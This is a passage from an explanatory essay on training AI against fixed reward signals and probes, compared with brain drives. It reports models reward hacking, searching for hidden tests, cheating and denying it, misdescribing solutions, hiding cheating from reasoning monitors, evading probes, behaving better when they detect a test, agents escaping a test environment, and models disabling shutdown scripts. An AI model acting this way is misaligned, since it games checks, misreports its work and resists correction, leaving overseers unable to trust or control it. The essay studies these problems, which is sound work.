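If a probe reads the same network that is being trained, the network can earn more reward by changing the activity the probe reads without changing its behaviour. Both *Features as Rewards* and *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) avoid this by reading a frozen model. In the second, a model learned to write practice tasks useful for training, and a probe on the frozen model estimated how useful each task was. The model could raise its reward only by writing different tasks, though it might still find useless ones that the probe rated highly.

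A drawback of this solution is that a probe on a frozen model only evaluates text that another model has written, whereas interoception senses the animal's own condition. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) points out that quite different internal processes can produce indistinguishable text and so receive the same reward. The paper proposes a small reward model, with about 46 million parameters, that scores patterns in attention, the mechanism by which a language model selects which earlier words to use. This kind of signal provides more information about how a model reached its answer, but if the patterns come from the model being trained, training can change them.

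It isn't clear how long a fixed probe keeps its meaning as a network changes. In a preliminary run for *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes worked almost exactly as well after reinforcement learning as before. But the direction of the networks' activity had barely changed, with an average similarity of at least 0.9998 (1 means no change), so the researchers drew no conclusion about reinforcement learning in general. In the main study, probes carried over to distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs. Activity had changed more in these models, with similarities of 0.79 to 0.96.

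Probes and reward models are closer to Byrnes's predictors than to the steering subsystem. In the brain, the predictors keep changing, and a fixed circuit corrects them when food or pain arrives. When engineers freeze a probe or a reward model, they are freezing a predictor, usually because they have nothing as simple and reliable as that circuit to correct it. Its mistakes then remain until someone notices them and supplies new labels.

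### What engineers can do that genes could not

Genes had to specify the brain's wiring before the brain learned anything, but engineers can wait until a network has learned a concept and then look for it. Turner's engineer could train the AI first, then show it pictures with and without trees and fit a probe. Engineers can also edit what they find. In 2024 Anthropic amplified a pattern that represented the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and the model began to bring up the bridge in almost every conversation.

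Engineers can even search without deciding in advance which concept to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a piece of internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. If a description leaves out too much, the reconstruction is poor. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested without mentioning this in its output. Training rewards only the reconstruction, so it doesn't directly ensure that the descriptions are accurate. The researchers checked their findings with other methods.

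This advantage is far from complete. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how networks work, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what they write. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, test and use monitoring tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

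Some researchers are more hopeful about a full understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues for the working hypothesis that most individual neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. Much of the field had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because the last layer of an early image model looked too muddled to interpret. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, (2026) found that neurons in language models respond selectively and that short descriptions can predict when they respond.

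Even if it is right, Byrnes doubts that inspection would be enough for an AI that learns continually, as brains do. Such an AI might have millions of concepts to check, some as hard to put into words as a charismatic salesperson's tricks, and all could change as it learned. A company that kept pausing its AI to inspect it might lose out to a less careful competitor.

### Sugar and human flourishing

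Besides finding a concept, we also need a way to detect the thing it refers to, and no sensor responds to human flourishing. A sugar detector can be simple because the tongue has receptors for sugar, and a sweet taste was usually a good sign of nutrients where animals evolved.

A probe might well find the concept of flourishing in a language model, because people have written so much about it. But a reward based on that probe would depend on how strongly a text activated the concept, not on whether anyone's life improved. A moving speech about flourishing could score higher than a plan to repair drains, even if the repairs would help people more.

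The brain avoids this mistake with sugar because its predictors weaken if the sugar never arrives. To do the same for flourishing, engineers would need to know how people's lives had turned out. That is hard to know because the effects of advice can take years to appear, people disagree about what a good life is, and an AI could influence how people describe their own lives.

Balogh's simulation could leave all of this out, because whether someone got clean water in time is easy to observe. Engineers could build similar detectors for some real harms, such as injuries or poisoning. An AI guided only by these detectors would have a reason to keep people alive and unhurt, but not to care whether they were lonely, bored or free.

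## What breaks when a capable AI is trained against a fixed signal?

A fixed signal can fail even at the job it was built for, because training changes the AI while the signal stays the same. The AI may find unintended ways to score well, or learn to hide what the signal detects. Its concepts may change until the signal no longer matches them. An AI that can act on the world may interfere with the signal, and one with needs of its own may resist being switched off. Brains face versions of all these problems, though usually milder ones.

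### How the highest score can be a mistake

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. It can happen even when the signal is nearly always right. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real reward model that overrates apologies. Suppose a reward model has this flaw but scores all other answers correctly, and that one answer in 200 is a profuse apology that deserves 2 but scores 12. The quality of the rest is spread evenly between 0 and 10. An AI writes several answers and submits the one with the highest score.

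| Answers to choose from | Chance that an apology wins | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 5% | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 39% | 10.7 | 6.8 |
| 500 | 92% | 11.8 | 2.7 |

Picking the answer with the highest reward model score helps a great deal when there are ten answers to choose from. When there are 500, it gives a worse result than choosing at random, even though the top score is higher. The reward model scores one answer in 200 wrongly in both cases, but whenever a wrongly scored answer appears, it has the highest score and gets picked.

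Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Choosing from more answers can still help despite the curse. If errors and true quality follow bell curves of the same width, centred on zero, the chosen answer's true quality averages half its score and keeps rising as the number of answers grows. Quality falls in the table because the errors are rare but very large. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under common conditions, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses only once.

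*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured the effect with a small language model that wrote up to 512 answers to each question. On school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 with 512 answers. On a varied set of hard reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent.

Training has a similar effect, because a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to give the kinds that score well. In the real case, the model apologised so persistently that training collapsed. A fixed signal can't correct this, because a mistaken score of 12 has the same effect on training as a deserved one. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why the scoring mistakes tend to get worse. The reward model learned from the answers of an earlier version of the AI, and as training continues, the answers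 it has to score become less and less like those. A more capable AI will also find high-scoring answers that a weaker one would never reach.

Developers can retrain the reward model as the AI changes. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that this reduced the problem, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that one repaired reward, for a simulated glucose-monitoring task, failed again after much longer training, while another, for managing a simulated pandemic, kept working. Retraining on new human judgements also works only if people keep recognising what is wrong with the signal.

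Yu and colleagues suggest making the AI cautious instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Its predictions are poor for unusual answers, so its error shows how unfamiliar an answer is:

cautious score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising prediction error reverses a common method of making agents curious, which rewards it. With the penalty, accuracy on the maths problems peaked at 82.6 per cent and was still 81.1 per cent with 512 answers. On the reasoning tasks, accuracy still fell from 18.5 to 11.0 per cent. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked better on those tasks, which suggests that the reward model was already a poor guide to them. The method could also reject an excellent answer because it is unusual.

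### How often do current models cheat?

In programming, the signal is usually a set of tests that the code must pass. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading models new problems in an environment where they couldn't find the answer. Nearly every model still tried to find it, mostly on the hardest problems. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, and some searched the whole file system for hidden tests or a newer copy of the code. Gui thinks they learned to do this in training environments where the answer had leaked. That fits Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, including "look for the answer".

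The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most denied it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

Encouragingly, some newer models cheat much less. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety tests of AI models, found that across 25 scenarios OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports a rate of 62.8 per cent for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such large differences suggest that developers can reduce cheating considerably.

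But a model may behave better because it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs in one environment. When a sentence at the start of the prompt described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7 per cent. The same sentence lowered the previous version's figure only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 also misdescribed some of its solutions, which at first made its cheating look like a grader's mistake. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work.

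Brains can also overvalue a signal, as birds do with giant eggs and people do with ultra-processed food. People are partly protected because they try only a limited number of foods in a lifetime, which is more like choosing from 10 answers than from 500. Food companies weaken this protection because they can test many recipes and sell the ones people eat most of. Competing drives also help, since someone who finds an unusually rewarding food will still get full, tired or lonely. Over many generations, natural selection can also recalibrate the signal, but only as animals misled by the old signal die or fail to reproduce.

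AI agents can make one another more likely to cheat, whereas people often restrain someone who cheats or overindulges. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the work had been accepted, 94 per cent of them cheated. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On new problems, where agents could see no teammates' work, 70 per cent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't. People copy cheats too, but a group of agents has no independent check on cheating if all of them are inclined to copy it.

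### Penalising what a model thinks

If a model hides its cheating, developers might want to train on its thoughts instead of its answers. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers could penalise any reasoning that mentions a shortcut. Suppose a shortcut always earns 10 points and honest work earns 3 on average. A penalty of 8 for mentioning the shortcut changes the options as follows:

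| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 3 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 2 |
| Takes the shortcut silently | 10 |

The penalty makes honesty better than open cheating, but silent cheating is still the best option. Increasing the penalty wouldn't change this.

Google has seen this happen by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. According to further details from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), this was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. Signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, so the model wasn't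 just becoming more honest. In a similar run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had produced the same effect deliberately in 2025. They penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, and it learned to hide the intention while still cheating. The best-known remedy, which Google follows, is to read the reasoning but never train on it. This preserves the reasoning as evidence, but developers can't use it as a reward.

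Training against a probe, which reads a model's internal activity, doesn't always cause the same problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward makes the text that earned it more likely. Written reasoning is text, so penalising it directly favours different wording. A penalty based on a probe also acts through the text, and changes the internal activity only as a side effect. The risk is greater if the training algorithm can calculate how each connection in the network affects the probe's reading, because it can then adjust those connections to improve the reading.

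Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). They gave models programming tasks where cheating was possible by writing the expected test results into the code, and penalised the models when a probe detected deception. Some models became honest. Others kept cheating but added a justification that made the probe less likely to detect it. In some models, the internal activity changed so much that the probe no longer detected deception, but this happened with or without the penalty. Combining a strong penalty from the probe with a strong penalty for drifting from the original model could produce honest behaviour.

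Two earlier studies also found mixed results. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a lie detector to help decide which answers to reward. Some of their models deceived more than 85 per cent of the time, but models trained with a sufficiently accurate detector, or a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model, were honest. Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner (2025), in *RL-Obfuscation*, rewarded models specifically for evading probes. The models easily evaded probes that judged each fragment of text separately, but much less easily evaded probes that drew on the whole text. So it may be possible to train against a probe safely, but developers would need another way to check whether it had worked.

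A person who feels dread on seeing a bill can remove the feeling by paying the bill or by leaving the envelope unopened. In Byrnes's theory, both bring relief because both get rid of the unpleasant forecast. The brain therefore has this problem too, and people do avoid thinking about things that upset them. But they can't easily avoid the consequences. If the bill stays unpaid, bailiffs eventually arrive, and the predictors learn from the unpleasantness that follows. People also have poor access to their own circuits. Someone can try not to think about the bill, but can't directly weaken the connection that produces the dread.

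### When the learner's concepts change

*The Obfuscation Atlas* shows that a probe can stop working even if nothing rewards the model for evading it. The simplest probe looks for activity in a particular direction, meaning a particular pattern across many cells of the network. If the concept's direction turns by an angle θ and nothing else changes, then:

new reading = old reading × cos θ

When the concept's direction has turned 60 degrees away from the probe's, the reading is half what it was, and at 90 degrees it is zero, even though the model may use the concept as much as ever. Another concept may also turn towards the probe's direction and start to trigger it.

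*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* found that a model's internal activity for the same question and answer differed significantly between stages of training. But in the preliminary run that tested probes before and after reinforcement learning, activity hardly changed. Longer training, or an AI that never stops learning, would give the activity more opportunity to change.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives the reward model information about the learner's current internal activity, so that the reward model can adapt as the learner changes. Engineers could similarly refit a probe every few days with new labelled examples. Either method can keep track of a concept as the learner's internal code for it changes. But a signal that adapts to the learner could also adapt to the learner's mistakes, so it needs evidence from outside the learner. People can easily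 provide that evidence for "tree" by labelling new pictures, but "honest" is harder because they may not know which answers were lies.

The code for a concept changes in brains as well. In 2021 Carl Schoonover, Andrew Fink and colleagues recorded cells in a part of the mouse cortex that handles smell. A decoder that could identify smells from the cells' responses on the first day did little better than chance 32 days later. If a mouse's drives relied on fixed connections to these cells, the drives would soon respond to the wrong smells. Byrnes's predictors could adjust to the changes because they keep learning, unlike a frozen probe.

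Sometimes the concept itself changes, not just the code for it. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a person whose breathing had permanently stopped was soon dead by anyone's definition. Then ventilators made it possible to keep a heart beating after the brain had stopped working. Doctors had to decide whether such patients were dead, and examining them could not settle it. An AI trained never to cause a death would face similar questions, such as whether destroying a frozen embryo or a simulated person counts as causing a death. People limit the problem by arguing about new cases, passing laws and changing their concepts fairly slowly. An AI that learned much faster could settle such questions in its own way before anyone noticed they had come up.

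### Acting on the source of the signal

LeCun's cost module is unchangeable in the sense that learning doesn't alter it. But it is still a program, and an AI that can use computers might edit it or change its inputs. Suppose an AI chooses whatever gives the highest expected total score over its next 1,000 tasks. Honest work scores 6 points per task. Altering the scoring program scores 10 points per task if it succeeds, but nothing if the AI is caught. Honest work would total 6,000 points and successful tampering 10,000, so tampering gives the higher expected score if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If honest work scored 9 points per task, the threshold would be 90 per cent.

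In July 2026, in connection with a test of their abilities, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Turner argues that a trained AI won't necessarily care about its score. If it has come to value solving problems, changing the scoring program won't solve any, and it may even want to protect the program from changes that would alter its values. This is the best reason to think that tampering isn't inevitable. But an AI that doesn't value reward may still tamper out of a habit of looking for shortcuts. InternetUA describes Anthropic research, published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

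Engineers can also make tampering harder by running the scoring program on a separate machine the AI can't reach. Gui's environment was set up this way, and the models' attempts to find the answer failed. The attempts were still a warning, because a later model might notice a weakness the engineers missed.

People would tamper with their own reward circuits more often if it were easier. The skull protects the brain, few people know which cells they would need to stimulate, and surgery requires other people's help. An AI that could read and edit its own code would face none of these obstacles unless its developers built equivalents.

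### Needs and the off switch

An agent that needs energy may have a reason to stop people from switching it off, but the strength of that reason depends on details of the reward. Suppose a robot's energy is 10 below its set point and its drive is the square of that distance, or 100. If it is about to recharge fully, it expects a reward of 100 for bringing the drive to zero. If being switched off first would lose it this reward and no later rewards counted, it would accept any penalty below 100 to stay on until it had recharged.

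Once the robot is fully charged, this reason disappears. From then on its energy can only fall and recover, and if later rewards count for less, the gain from recharging never quite makes up for the earlier loss. By this measure the robot would do slightly better switched off. But if its designers instead give it 1 point for every step that its energy is in range, and each point loses 1 per cent of its value per step of delay, a future spent in range is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100 points, even to a fully charged robot. Two rewards that both keep a battery charged can thus create opposite incentives about being switched off.

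An agent with a task has a reason to stay on even if it has no internal needs, because it can't finish the task while it is switched off. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish told language models, which had no such needs, that they might be shut down while working through some simple problems. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown program so that they could finish, even when told not to interfere with it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda argued that at least one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was confused about which instruction mattered more. It stopped interfering once the prompt said clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority. That explanation works less well for the models that ignored an explicit instruction.

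So removing a need wouldn't solve the problem, but adding one could make it worse. A clear instruction might settle a conflict between two tasks, but a need would persist regardless of instructions. Designers could try to make the agent indifferent to being switched off, for example by giving it the same reward either way. They would have to do this for all its goals, because any goal it could pursue better while switched on would give it a reason to resist.

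People resist being killed, but they accept a general anaesthetic if they trust the surgeon and expect to wake up. Developers can save an AI and start it again later, so switching it off could be more like an anaesthetic than death. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep all the models it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. A person's urge to survive does limited damage because people have one body, depend on others and eventually die, but an AI might be able to copy itself to other computers.

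### Could an AI with needs be harmed?

If an AI's hunger felt like something, leaving it hungry would be a moral matter as well as a technical one. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks such feelings are unlikely in anything like today's computers. In *Being You* (2021), he argues that conscious experience grows out of the brain's predictions about the living body, and that the most basic of these predictions serve to keep that body alive. A living cell dies unless it keeps repairing and rebuilding itself, whereas a robot's energy level is a number in a program, and the chips that store it are in no danger when it falls. On this view, an artificial drive could control behaviour without being felt.

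The philosopher David Chalmers disagrees that the material matters. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person would behave just as before and still say their toothache hurt. If chips couldn't support experience, the pain must have faded or vanished without the person noticing. Chalmers finds this very implausible and concludes that experience depends on how a system is organised.

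The argument depends on whether a chip could do everything a neuron does. Seth doubts it, because neurons also have to feed themselves and clear their own waste, and these processes affect how they fire. A chip that copied all of this might have to be alive. Even if Chalmers is right, an AI with a battery level wouldn't necessarily feel hunger, since its organisation could be nothing like a brain's. A thermostat also corrects departures from a target, and few people think it has feelings.

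In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed that engineers build robots from soft, easily damaged materials and have them regulate their own condition. They suggested that such robots might develop something equivalent to feelings, which would help them behave intelligently. If so, the vulnerability that gives a robot a reason to look after itself could also make it able to suffer. Because of this risk, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called in 2021 for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so.

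The example of brains isn't reassuring, because natural selection didn't limit suffering for the animal's sake. Hunger can be agonising, and that is partly why it helps the animal's genes spread. Engineers could at least try to avoid copying this. They could have a robot start looking for a charger when its battery is half full, and make the penalty for running low no larger than necessary.
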